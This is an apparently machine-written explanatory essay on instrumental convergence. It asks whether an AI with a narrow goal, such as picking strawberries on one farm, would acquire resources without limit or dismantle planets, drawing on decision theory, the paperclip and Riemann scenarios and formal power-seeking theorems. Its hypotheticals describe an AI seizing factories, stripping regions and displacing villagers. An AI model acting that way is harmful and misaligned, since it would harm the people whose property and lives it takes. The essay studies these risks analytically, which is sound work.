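# Would an AI's narrow goals lead it to dismantle planets?

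## The question, its origin and its terms

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that chooses its actions based on the results it expects from them. Researchers have long worried that a very capable agent would take over far more of the physical world than its makers intended, even dismantling whole planets for their matter and energy. This worry rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, including material resources. Researchers disagree about how widely the thesis applies, and much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the agent's goals are.

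Two imaginary agents mark out the range. One, the collector, wants as many resources as it can get. The other, the picker, wants the strawberries gathered on one particular farm. Suppose that both could dismantle a planet if they chose to. For the collector a planet is part of the goal itself, and every tonne of it counts. For the picker a planet could only ever be a means, and it is far from obvious what a strawberry harvest would need one for. ("Wants" carries no claim about feelings here. It means only that the agent's choices steer towards a certain result.)

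### Terms

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives good food as an example of a terminal goal and plastic as an example of an instrumental one, since people make plastic because it is useful and hardly anyone loves making it. On the farm, the picker's terminal goal is the gathered strawberries, and its instrumental goals include baskets, a working robot arm and a weather forecast. Iron could be either kind of goal. The picker might want it for tools but would lose interest once the harvest was in, because in a well-functioning mind instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful. The collector would never lose interest,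 because its goal is terminal resource-seeking, which means gathering resources for their own sake.

The scope of a goal is the range of places, times and quantities over which outcomes matter to the agent. The picker's goal covers one farm, one summer and however many berries grow there. Small changes in wording can widen that scope considerably. "Gather this farm's strawberries every summer, for ever" removes the limit on time, and "grow and gather as many strawberries as possible on this farm" removes the limit on quantity. Scope does not limit where the agent may act, so a picker that cares about nothing outside the farm can still order diesel from overseas.

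A goal is satiable if, beyond some finite amount, further resources don't advance it, and open-ended if further resources always advance it. According to *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, an agent would use every joule of energy it could reach if for every plan there were a better one that used one joule more. Let V(R) be the best result the agent can expect with resources R. For an open-ended goal, V keeps rising however large R becomes. For a satiable goal, V is flat beyond some amount R*. If two robots and a truck are enough for the harvest, and a third robot would add nothing, then they are the picker's R*.

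A goal's scope does not determine whether it is satiable. An agent that wants one flag planted on each planet of the Solar System has a goal of wide scope, but a modest fleet of spacecraft would satisfy it. Arbital gives an example of the reverse, an agent that wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible. This goal concerns only a few square centimetres, but the agent could always do more to keep the button pressed, such as building another fortress around it or storing more energy.

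The remaining term, expected utility, concerns choice between plans whose results are uncertain. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability under the plan, and adds up:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

Suppose the picker assigns a value of 1 to a complete harvest and 0 to anything less. One robot completes the harvest with probability 0.98, so the expected utility of sending one robot is 0.98. Sending two raises it to 0.99. A picker that maximises expected utility therefore sends two, and the price of the extra robot doesn't affect the decision unless the utility function includes it or the robot has some other use that the agent values. The collector applies the same rule to tonnes in hand, so it prefers a 90% chance of ten tonnes, which has an expected value of nine, to a certain eight. This is an idealisation. Nobody has built a machine that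 calculates expected utility over every outcome in the world, but most of the classic arguments about planets assume an agent that behaves roughly as if it did.

### Why different goals might call for the same means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence and gave it its usual form. He argued that certain instrumental goals make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals (his term for terminal goals) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The goals he discussed were preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, improving technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008, using the phrase "basic drives". Bostrom thought the phrase misleading, since nobody would say that people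 have a drive to file tax returns, even though most people file them because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

Bostrom argued that an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into computers, spare systems or defences, at least one of which would serve almost any goal. Such technology would also greatly reduce the effort needed to acquire resources. By designing and launching a single spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, an agent could settle a large part of the observable universe. Even a very slight benefit from more resources would then be reason enough to acquire them. Bostrom allowed that an agent without such technology may find expansion not worth the effort, and that an agent with rivals may find everything already taken.

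The same paper contains a companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The strawberry-picker example depends on this thesis, because without it one might expect an AI intelligent enough to dismantle planets to no longer have picking strawberries as its final goal.

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that intelligence and goals are separate, but draws the opposite conclusion. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he attributed fears of machines that seize the world to "a parochial alpha-male psychology" projected onto the idea of intelligence. That objection would be fair against a theory that intelligent machines want power for its own sake, but instrumental convergence doesn't assume this. Arbital gives the example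 of air passengers, who all have tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. A machine that also valued resources for their own sake might even do worse at its real goal, because it would have a reason to keep material that it ought to be using up.

So the collector is a special case, in which a means has become an end, and not a typical product of instrumental convergence. Natural selection produced such a case in humans by making them curious, so that they value knowledge for its own sake and not only for its use. Some routes of AI development might have a similar effect. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to a scenario of rapid AI progress, considers resources and power among the things that training might lead a system to want for their own sake.

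The picker is the harder case, partly because the thesis is a claim about what holds by default, not about every goal. Even the default claim is contested. *Instrumental Convergence?*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to examine whether it holds when an agent's desires are picked at random. To show that an agent would take planets apart, one has to show that no plan that leaves them alone would serve the agent's goals better, not just that taking them apart would help. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one, which leaves more money for everything else the traveller wants.

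Arbital describes one kind of agent that should take only the minimum. Its goals can be satisfied with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time, and its utility function also penalises large effects on the world. The picker's goal looks bounded, but nothing in it penalises large effects. Much of the disagreement is about whether a bounded goal is enough without that penalty. Bostrom thought that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to harvest the cosmos beyond it.

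### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

Two stories turned this argument about resources in general into a worry about planets. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. In the version that became standard, the machine manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. In a more detailed account, from a book review on the website Fourmilab, the machine uses up the Earth, then disassembles the other planets of the Solar System and sends self-reproducing probes to the stars, where they make paperclips and more probes.

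The story works only if one more paperclip is always worth having, wherever and whenever the machine makes it. The machine must also have no other goal that competes for the same matter, and no opponent able to stop it. If all of this holds, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that the machine would dismantle planets. Arbital supposes for illustration that it could make 10^55 paperclips out of everything within reach. Anyone who expects it to behave more gently, for instance by trading with humans and respecting their property, has to explain how the gentler plan yields more than 10^55. The strawberry picker has no similar reason to dismantle planets, because the farm grows a limited number of strawberries and dismantling planets adds none to this year's crop. A number in the goal doesn't remove every risk, however. Bostrom argued that even a machine asked for exactly one million paperclips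 could go on acquiring resources in order to check its count. But the paperclip maker's direct reason to acquire without limit comes from the words "as many as possible", which the picker's goal does not contain.

The other story concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once suggested that a program designed to settle it might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Bostrom extended the scenario to the Solar System, which his machine turns into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as well as possible, along with the people who wanted the answer.

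The mathematicians want only a yes or a no, so the machine's demand for resources comes entirely from the difficulty of the problem. The story also assumes that more computation keeps improving the chance of a correct answer, that the machine has no deadline, and that nothing in its utility function penalizes the use of hardware. Much of the story depends on the problem being hard. If an ordinary data centre found a short proof, the only use left for Jupiter would be to check the proof again.

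Bostrom calls both outcomes infrastructure profusion, in which an agent fills the world with equipment to serve some goal and the equipment causes the harm. The Riemann machine is the closer parallel to the strawberry picker, because each has one definite result to reach, after which it has in some sense finished. But picking strawberries is easy, unlike settling the Riemann hypothesis, and the harvest has to be in by August. *Superintelligence 12* lists easily fulfilled goals and short time horizons among the features that should make investing in infrastructure less attractive than getting on with the job.

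### Where the strawberries come from

Strawberries came into this literature through Yudkowsky, who used them as an example of a small, bounded task. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* is about how to convey to a machine a goal such as "just give Sally a strawberry", where neither a plastic strawberry nor a poisonous one will do. The entry deliberately leaves out most of the usual difficulties, including side effects, machines that rob people to get the fruit, and the whole of human values. A strawberry is a suitable example because people agree well enough on what one is and because handing one over is a local event.

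The example is part of wider work on what alignment researchers call task-based AI, which carries out short-term jobs its users pick rather than running the world on a long-term plan of its own. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes these jobs as ones a system can accomplish once and for all, in limited space and time and with limited effort. The example makes the limit on space explicit by placing the strawberries on one named farm.

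In *Goal-concept identification*, the strawberry goal may be combined with other safeguards, including low impact and mild optimisation (roughly, a tendency not to push any plan to its extreme). The picker's only safeguard is the smallness of its task, so the origin of the strawberry example offers less reassurance about the picker than it might seem to.

### Two questions that people run together

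Someone who asks whether a strawberry-gathering AI would dismantle planets may be asking either of two things.

One question is how many resources an agent could use in pursuing a goal that is fixed in advance. The answer depends on decision theory, specifically how the agent treats small doubts and small gains, and on physics, specifically what resources dismantling a planet would require and how long it would take. It doesn't depend on how engineers train AI systems. The paperclip and Riemann stories concern only this question, since both begin with a machine that already has its goal.

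Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting a network until it behaves well on the tasks they give it. They do not write in a utility function, so whatever goals the system ends up with are a by-product of training. A system trained on thousands of small errands might acquire the general goal of completing as many errands as possible. Or its goals might have no meaning at the scale of planets, in which case an expected-utility calculation could not rank outcomes at that scale.

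Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. A proof that a perfect maximiser with a goal the size of a farm would still want Jupiter would not establish how likely anyone is to build one. Arbital makes the same reservation about instrumental convergence as a whole, which describes the space of possible agents and makes no prediction about any particular laboratory. Conversely, an AI system that fetches a file today and then stops is some evidence about the goals that present training produces, but very weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do if it cared only about that file.

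## How much a goal confined to one farm can use

### When more resources are worth getting

An agent's demand for resources depends on what they would do for its goal and what they would cost to get. Let R be the resources the agent already holds and r a further amount. Let f be the function that turns resources into results, such as kilograms of berries gathered, and let U give the value of those results to the agent. The agent seeks r when

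U(f(R + r)) − U(f(R)) > c(r)

where c(r) is the cost of getting r, in the same units of value. When results are certain, U(f(R)) is simply V(R), the best result the agent can expect with resources R.

Only losses that matter to the agent count, so the price of a robot counts only if the picker could have used the money to get more berries. Time spent waiting for a delivery counts if berries rot in the meantime. The risk that an angry neighbour will block the gate also counts.

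The left side of the rule is never negative if the new resources only add options. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) show in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that adding options cannot lower the best value an agent can attain if every old option stays available at no extra cost, though the increase may be zero. They also point out that real acquisition takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke a response. All of these effects belong in c(r). If the gain and the cost are both zero, the agent has no reason either to take r or to leave it alone.

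Demand for resources can end because more resources stop producing more results. For example, once a field has no ripe berries left, no amount of equipment will get another ripe berry out of it today.

Demand can also end because U levels off. An agent that wants a hundred jars of jam could perhaps make a thousand, but the extra jars are worth nothing to it. Here the levelling off is complete. In other cases it is only gradual, as in a function that *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes as an ideal for the way AI systems value money and other resources:

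u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

In this formula, w is the agent's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With α at 0.01, the first $100 brings u to 0.63 and $1,000 brings it to 0.99995. Since u can never exceed 1, all the remaining wealth in the universe could add less than 0.00005. The curve never becomes flat, so the agent would still take that wealth if doing so had no downside. A bounded utility function of this kind therefore makes the remaining gains so small that almost any downside outweighs them, though it does not strictly make the goal satiable.

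One such drawback is the risk of failure. Suppose an agent with this function thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing everything and a 51% chance of receiving a payment its developers have promised. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, a promise of about $394 is enough to make it prefer the payment. If its utility rose in a straight line with resources, it would prefer the payment only if it were worth more than half the universe, even if it trusted the promise completely. The difference between these two kinds of agent disappears if they are almost certain they would succeed, because then nothing deters them from trying.

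Rising costs can stop an agent from acquiring more even if neither f nor U levels off completely. Andrew Kao, an economics PhD student at Harvard, described in an online discussion how economists usually treat something people always want more of: each extra unit adds less utility and costs more, so people choose a finite amount. If the nth tonne of iron is worth 100/n to an agent and costs n to fetch, the agent stops at about ten tonnes, though it would still take an eleventh if fetching it cost nothing. This is probably the least dependable of the limits for a very capable agent, because better technology lowers the cost of fetching things and so makes more of them worth fetching. The other limits depend on the goal and what it leaves room for, and lower costs don't change either.

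If an agent values several things, one open-ended preference is enough to make its total demand for resources open-ended. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument with a human example. A diver wants only so much oxygen, but a person who also wants to make the world better can always use more resources.

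Suppose the picker has a faint liking for iron and values a tonne of it as much as one berry. During the harvest it ignores iron, because an hour of picking is worth thousands of berries. Once the field is bare, picking yields nothing, so the picker can mine iron without sacrificing its main goal. The arithmetic is correct as long as nothing else the picker values counts against mining, but it doesn't show how likely a trained system is to have a stray preference of this kind.

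The same page adds that satisfying a satiable goal may still take an enormous amount of resources. An agent that would be satisfied with a whole solar system has a finite R*, but that limit would do little to protect anyone who lives there. So it matters how large R* is for a farm.

### One hectare and one season

An AI might have the goal "gather this season's ripe berries on this hectare". Suppose 400 kg of berries ripen each day for 50 days, 20 tonnes in all, and any berries not picked the day they ripen spoil. If each robot can pick 200 kg a day, one robot gathers 10 tonnes and two gather all 20, so a third would not increase the harvest.

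Suppose each kilogram of strawberries is worth 1 to the picker and each robot costs the equivalent of 1,000. The first two robots bring in 10,000 each, but a third brings in nothing, so the picker would have no reason to get it even if robots were free. Making the picker care more about strawberries wouldn't change this. Even if every kilogram were worth a million, the third robot would add no value because it would add no strawberries.

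The robots need little energy. If each draws 500 watts for ten hours a day, the two use about 1.8 × 10^9 joules over the harvest. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the energy of sunlight on land at roughly 10^7 joules per square metre per day, which is 10^11 joules per day for a hectare. Over the whole harvest, then, the robots use about 2% of the energy that reaches the field as sunlight in a single day. Building them also takes energy, but the agent has to do that only once.

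Dismantling a planet would add nothing to this harvest. The calculation assumes that the picker can tell when the field is bare and sees no need to guard the crates. A picker that was unsure it had finished, or that wanted to protect the crates, could have a use for more resources.

The picker's instructions limit place and time but not effort. *Task goal*, an entry on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, also requires a limit on effort before a goal counts as a task. That limit need not be explicit as long as extra effort gathers no extra berries, so whether the goal is a task depends on f and U as well as on its wording.

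### Changing the goal one element at a time

**Quantity.** If the goal is to gather five tonnes, one robot can finish in 25 days, and U levels off while berries are still ripening. "Gather as many as possible" has the same result as the original goal, though it sounds more dangerous, because the field ripens 20 tonnes whatever the picker does. The danger begins when the agent can increase the supply. If the goal is to "grow and gather as many as possible on this hectare this season", the agent can use lamps, fertiliser, warmth, extra carbon dioxide and shelves of plants stacked above the soil. Its demand for resources now continues well past two robots, until the hectare can't turn any more of them into fruit before the season ends.

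Without the limit on place, the goal becomes "Gather this season's ripe berries anywhere", which covers every strawberry field on Earth. Farmers harvest about ten million tonnes a year, so at two robots for every 20 tonnes the agent needs a million robots. Building and using them could do a lot of harm to anyone who owns a strawberry field or needs the steel. But no strawberries grow on other planets, and the agent has no use for more than a million robots. Removing the limit on place therefore multiplies R* by 500,000 but leaves it finite.

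**Time.** Suppose instead that the agent wants a harvest from this hectare every season, forever. As long as the Sun shines on the field, picking each harvest takes the same 1.8 × 10^9 joules. A billion harvests take 1.8 × 10^18 joules, which the Earth receives from the Sun in about ten seconds. If each robot weighs half a tonne, lasts ten years and is never recycled, the replacements use 10^11 kg of material over the billion years, roughly the mass of a cube of iron 230 metres on a side.

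These amounts are tiny compared with a planet, but the goal is open-ended, so the total keeps growing. Any finite store of fuel and parts eventually runs out, but a larger one lasts more seasons. After the Sun fades, the agent would also have to supply the plants' light. A planet would therefore eventually be useful as a store.

How much that matters to the agent depends on how much it values distant harvests. If each season counts for 10% less than the one before, an endless series of seasons is worth only ten times the first, and everything after the hundredth is worth less than 0.0003 of the first season. Almost any drawback of stockpiling would then outweigh its benefit. If all seasons count equally, U never levels off.

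**Means.** Allowing the agent to gather the berries "by any method" instead of "by picking" usually reduces what it needs. The agent can still pick, so it will switch methods only if the new one is at least as good. A machine that shakes the plants over a tray might replace both robots. For a fixed harvest, freedom over means gives the agent no use for a planet, although it does permit methods that a farmer would hate. If the goal is to grow as many berries as possible, the same freedom raises the point at which f levels off, because the agent can replace the soil with something more productive.

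| Goal | Where demand stops | What a planet's resources would add |
|---|---|---|
| This season's ripe berries on this hectare | Two robots | Nothing |
| Five tonnes of those berries | One robot for 25 days | Nothing |
| Grow and gather as many as possible on this hectare this season | Where the hectare can absorb no more light, heat or equipment | Almost nothing, since a tiny fraction of a planet would be enough |
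| This season's ripe berries anywhere | About a million robots | Nothing beyond the materials for the robots |
| A harvest from this hectare every season, for ever | No final amount, although each year needs very little | Fuel and spare parts for the far future |
| This season's ripe berries on this hectare, by any method | Two robots or less | Nothing |
| Grow and gather as many as possible, anywhere, for ever, by any method | No limit except what the agent can reach | Growing space, energy and building material |

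The goal in the last row is the paperclip maker's goal applied to fruit, and it takes more than one change to produce it. Even an agent that wants as many strawberries as possible anywhere has little use for Jupiter if counting stops in August, because it could not get there and grow anything by then. An agent has a direct reason to take planets apart when it can keep increasing the supply and has the space and time to do so.

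### How much power a hectare can get rid of

The most demanding goal that still concerns a single hectare is to grow as many strawberries there as possible, forever. The rate at which heat can escape from the farm roughly limits how much energy the agent could use for this. Almost all the energy that lamps, pumps and computers consume becomes heat, and if it can't escape as fast as they produce it, the farm gets hotter until the plants die.

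A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. At 300 K, or 27°C, an ideal radiating surface gives off 5.67 × 10^−8 × 300^4 ≈ 459 watts per square metre. A hectare is 10,000 square metres, so it radiates about 4.6 megawatts (MW), or roughly 5. A billion years is 3.16 × 10^16 seconds, and using 5 MW for that long takes about 1.6 × 10^23 joules. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so it receives that much energy in about 11 days. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity would take more than a billion times as much.

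The figure for one season is far smaller. Running the hectare at 5 MW for 100 days takes about 4 × 10^13 joules, and the Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in less than a thousandth of a second.

This ceiling is only illustrative. The sunlight the field already absorbs counts towards the 5 MW, which lowers the limit on lamp power, but wind and evaporating water carry heat away, which raises it.

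An agent could also pump the heat out. If it covered the farm with radiators at 600 K, they would give off about 73 MW, 16 times as much as the same area at 300 K. Moving heat from 300 K to 600 K takes at least one joule of work for each joule moved, and the radiators have to give off that energy too. So at most half of the 73 MW can come from the farm itself, which limits it to about 37 MW, eight times the original figure. Running the farm and the pumps at this rate for a billion years would take about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in five months. Pipes to radiators outside the hectare, which the goal doesn't rule out, would raise the limit again.

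Building upward has a similar effect. On a square plot 100 metres wide, each two-metre storey adds 800 square metres of outside wall, which can radiate about 0.37 MW at 300 K. That is 37 watts for each square metre of floor, about a third of the average sunlight on open ground, so the plants inside would be short of light unless the agent also pumped heat away. A tower one kilometre high could use about 190 MW, and over a billion years it would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about thirteen months.

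This limit has a weakness, because a hectare measures only area and doesn't restrict how far the farm may extend above or below the ground. An agent that could keep adding storeys would keep finding uses for material until it reached the limits of engineering. Limiting the farm to ten metres above the soil would fix this, but the agent could still put pumps and radiators elsewhere.

### An agent that values only some regions

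Suppose a planet would be at least slightly useful to an agent that doesn't care about the planet itself. One might expect the agent to leave the planet alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to find out when it would.

The model's universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state at each time step. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its resources among the regions. Some actions require particular resources, and some return more than the agent put in. Resources include machines and techniques as well as matter and energy, so a spacecraft can be a resource, and the agent may be unable to affect distant regions without one.

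The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the state of region i when the agent finishes. The agent knows what every action will do and chooses a strategy with the highest total. What it does in one region can affect another only by changing the resources it has available. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ has the same value in every state of that region. The picker is indifferent to Mercury in this sense, and also to the village beside the farm.

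Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Their example is solar panels, which eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no initial resources. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it draws only on resources that the plan leaves unused.

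Their first theorem shows that if an optimal strategy exists, and a cheap lunch compatible with it exists in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then some optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. This is the tie in the acquisition rule. The agent neither gains nor loses utility by taking the resources, so its utility function doesn't determine whether it does.

The second theorem is stronger. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve outside region i without any resources from i. Suppose a cheap lunch in i would make possible a plan that achieves more than u outside i. If the agent is indifferent to i, every optimal strategy extracts something from i. This is because a strategy that extracts nothing from i is worth at most u plus the constant value of i. The plan made possible by the cheap lunch is worth more than u plus the same constant, so extracting nothing can't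 be optimal.

A third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let Δuᵢ be the difference in value between the best and worst states of region i. The conclusion still holds if the plan achieves more than u + Δuᵢ. Suppose the picker would give up at most 500 kg of berries to have the village in its best state rather than its worst. If resources from the village would add 501 kg to the harvest, every optimal strategy takes something from the village. This is the same acquisition rule, with the greatest possible damage to the region counted as the loss.

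All three conclusions concern at least one act of extraction, which is far less than dismantling a planet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example called the Bit Universe to show how a region can lose nearly everything. Each region contains m bits, which can be 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If it is indifferent to one region, and the other regions contain at least m zeros between them, then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region or all but one. Burning any further bit left there would have provided the energy to make another 1 elsewhere.

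The condition about zeros matters a great deal for the farm. Suppose the only regions are the farm and a planet, with a million bits each. All but 100 of the farm's bits are already 1, and the agent starts with no energy. It needs 100 units to finish the farm, so every optimal strategy burns at least 100 of the planet's bits. The other 999,900 are no use to the agent, so an optimal strategy can burn them or leave them. A region in the Bit Universe loses everything because the agent always has more to do elsewhere, but the picker runs out of things to do.

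The theorems apply to the picker to a modest extent, because the steel for its robots has to come from outside the farm. They imply that it has a reason to take a tonne or so of steel from a region it doesn't value, but a reason to take a planet only if the planet would improve the harvest.

### Why more resources elsewhere may not protect a region

Some critics have argued that powerful machines would leave people alone because the universe has so much else to offer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this view to Frank Tipler and reply that an agent with access to the asteroids can take the Earth's resources as well. Anyone who claims it wouldn't has to show that the agent would lose more than it gained by taking them. They doubt that anyone can show this, because the Earth is a rich source of energy. They estimate that, in addition to the sunlight, plants and other living matter hold about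 10^8 joules per square metre of land, equal to about ten days of sunshine.

*Can the AI be satisfied…* makes the same argument with chimpanzees. People have plenty of land of their own, but they still destroy chimpanzee habitat because they don't have to choose between the two.

The reply is convincing for an agent with an open-ended goal. It is much weaker for a satiable one, which needs only R* and has no reason to use a second source once the first has supplied it. For such an agent, abundance elsewhere can protect a region if the resources there are also easier to get. But the picker's farm is on Earth, where steel and diesel are easiest for it to get, so it threatens the neighbours more than it threatens Mercury.

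### When the result fails

A region offers no "cheap lunch" if transport uses more resources than it brings back. If a tanker burns 1,200 litres of diesel to bring back 1,000, the agent ends up with less than it started with, and the theorems don't apply. The same is true of a distant planet if reaching it and sending its material home uses more resources than the material provides.

The model also largely leaves out delay. Only the final state counts towards utility, and the agent decides when to finish, so a cheap lunch that takes ten thousand years is as good as one that takes a week. This is badly wrong for a harvest that has to be in by August. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the model with utility added up over every time step until a fixed end. In that version, waiting for resources can lower the agent's utility, because the state of the farm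 in the meantime also counts.

The second theorem also doesn't apply when extra resources are useless, because it requires a plan that achieves more than u. If two robots already bring in every ripe berry, no plan that uses Mercury's material can do better, so the theorem gives no reason to use it. Even if reaching Mercury took fewer resources, the AI would still have no use for the material.

Taking resources by force can use up more than it gains if others resist effectively, for example if villagers can destroy each robot that comes for their steel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent in this position would do better to trade. They add that it would do so only while trade gained it more than force, and only if it were not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their model treats other agents crudely, as part of what happens when the agent acts in a region, and assumes that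 the agent can predict their behaviour.

The assumption that regions are separate also fails in some cases. Ash from a mine can fall on the strawberries next door. Such damage gives even an agent that cares only about the farm a reason to be careful nearby, but the model can represent it only as a change in the agent's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries between regions. They also acknowledge that no real system could maximise expected utility exactly, and that their results therefore don't establish when a limited agent would start to strip regions.

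Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues for drawing only limited conclusions from a result that depends on so specific an environment. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold across a wide range of goals and situations, but the result covers only those with separate regions and particular rules for resources. The proofs assume very little about what the agent values outside the region in question. But whether a planet is at risk depends on whether a cheap lunch exists and whether it would improve anything, and both depend on the goal and the surroundings together.

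Thorstad considers the first two theorems unsurprising, since everyone already knew that an agent with no concern for people would not treat them well. He compares this with his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He takes the third theorem more seriously because it covers agents that do care about the human region, but he objects that the result depends on how much they care. If designers gave the region a large enough weight, the agent would move resources into it from elsewhere. They could also use bounded utilities or risk aversion to make trading away the region's resources less attractive.

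This is a fair objection to any claim that the theorems show catastrophe is likely. But a large weight on a region would not be enough on its own to protect what is already there. In the Bit Universe, an agent that values a region still rearranges it, turning as many of its bits as it can into 1s and burning the rest. An agent that placed great value on strawberries growing in the village might bring in soil, water and light from every other region it could reach, and it would still replace the villagers' houses with strawberry beds.

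## What can keep an agent acquiring after the task is done

In the two-robot harvest, the picker knew when it had finished, had nothing to protect and had no other goals. If any one of these conditions is false, an agent with a small task could have some use for a planet.

### Doubt about a finished task

Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. If the goal were at least a million, the machine could go on making spares forever, in case some of the first million didn't count. An exact target rules out spares, but the machine can still count and recount its paperclips and inspect each one for defects. It can also build computers to search for some obscure way in which it might have failed, such as having hallucinated the paperclips or having false memories of making them. A sensible reasoner never puts the chance of such errors at exactly zero, so it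 always has a reason to check again. Allowing any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't solve the problem, because the machine can't be certain of having hit the wider target either.

Over-verification means spending ever more resources to become surer that a finished task is finished. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI whose only goal is for one particular car to be red. They suggest that it could probably find ways to spend extra energy on making sure of the colour and on defences to prevent anyone from painting the car blue.

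Neither example shows how much more certain an agent could become by using a planet's resources. For ordinary mistakes, the gain would be very small. Suppose the picker thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it missed some berries, and each sweep of the field has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking any that are there. If the sweeps go wrong independently, five clean sweeps reduce the doubt to about one in a million (10^−6), and three more sweeps of the hectare reduce it to about one in a billion (10^−9). Most of the remaining doubt comes from errors that all the sweeps share, such as a camera that can't see one variety of strawberry, or a memory of a harvest that never happened. More sweeps with the same camera and memory don't help with these. New instruments might, and so might more computing power, which is why Bostrom's machine could go on finding uses for matter.

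Bostrom attached a condition to this argument in a still smaller example, a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. The machine would keep testing them, and keep acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility and acquiring the resources had no relevant drawback. People usually don't meet this condition because they have other goals. Someone leaving home may go back once to check that the door is locked, but a tenth check would make them late for work. An agent with a single goal has nothing else for the checking to interfere with, so whatever stops it has to come from the goal itself.

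### A worked example

Let a complete harvest be worth 1 to the picker and anything less be worth 0. All 20 tonnes seem to be in the crates, with a 10^−6 chance that the picker has missed something without noticing. By seizing every factory in the district and building new kinds of sensor, it could reduce that chance to 10^−9. Assume for now that missed berries don't rot, so the picker would have time to gather any that it found. The gain is

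10^−6 − 10^−9 = 0.000000999

or just under a millionth of a harvest. But the factory owners may fight back and burn the crates. If the chance of this is 10^−4, the expected loss is about a ten-thousandth of a harvest, which is 100 times the gain. The picker should leave the factories alone.

If a picker is 99.9999% sure of its harvest, checking can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million, so it should refuse any check that adds a greater risk of losing the harvest. As it becomes surer, it can justify less risk. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would raise an agent's chance of success from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Better sensors, even perfect ones, would make the picker surer of its harvest, but it would still have good reason not to go after the factories.

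This reply depends heavily on the figure of 10^−4. A picker far stronger than the factory owners might put the risk at 10^−8, which would make the seizure worthwhile. The seizure would also be worthwhile if the picker could get the material without provoking anyone. So the reply becomes weaker as agents become more capable.

However, a picker that seizes the factories on these grounds has to trust its estimate of the risk more than its count of the berries, which is odd for an agent whose remaining doubts are about its own memory and senses. If it might have imagined the crates, it might also have imagined the owners' weakness. Its risk estimate of 10^−8 can hardly be right if there is a 10^−6 chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong in a way that would lose the harvest. This self-doubt doesn't rule out over-verification, but it makes it harder for an agent to reach the very low risks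 that would justify it.

### Failures that can no longer be put right

Finding a mistake is useful only if the agent can do something about it. Decision theorists measure the value of information as the difference between what an agent can expect if it decides with the information and what it can expect if it decides without it. As Bostrom noted in the same paper, information that will never affect any decision is worth nothing, unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake. The value of one more check is therefore

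P(undetected failure) × P(the check finds it) × P(the agent can still put it right) × the value of putting it right

minus whatever the check costs. Bostrom's argument about doubt shows that the first factor never reaches zero. The third factor can.

Berries left unpicked on the farm at the end of the day spoil, so a later sweep can't save them. A sweep at noon may find five kilograms in time to pick them. A sweep the next morning finds only rotten fruit, though it might also expose a fault in the robots that the picker can correct before they go out again. After the last day of the season, correcting the fault no longer helps. If five kilograms rotted unseen in July, turning Jupiter into a machine in September would not recover them.

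The paperclip machine has no deadline. Steel wire doesn't spoil, and if the count is one short, the machine can make the missing paperclip next week or in a thousand years. Checking the count therefore keeps some value for as long as the machine can still bend wire.

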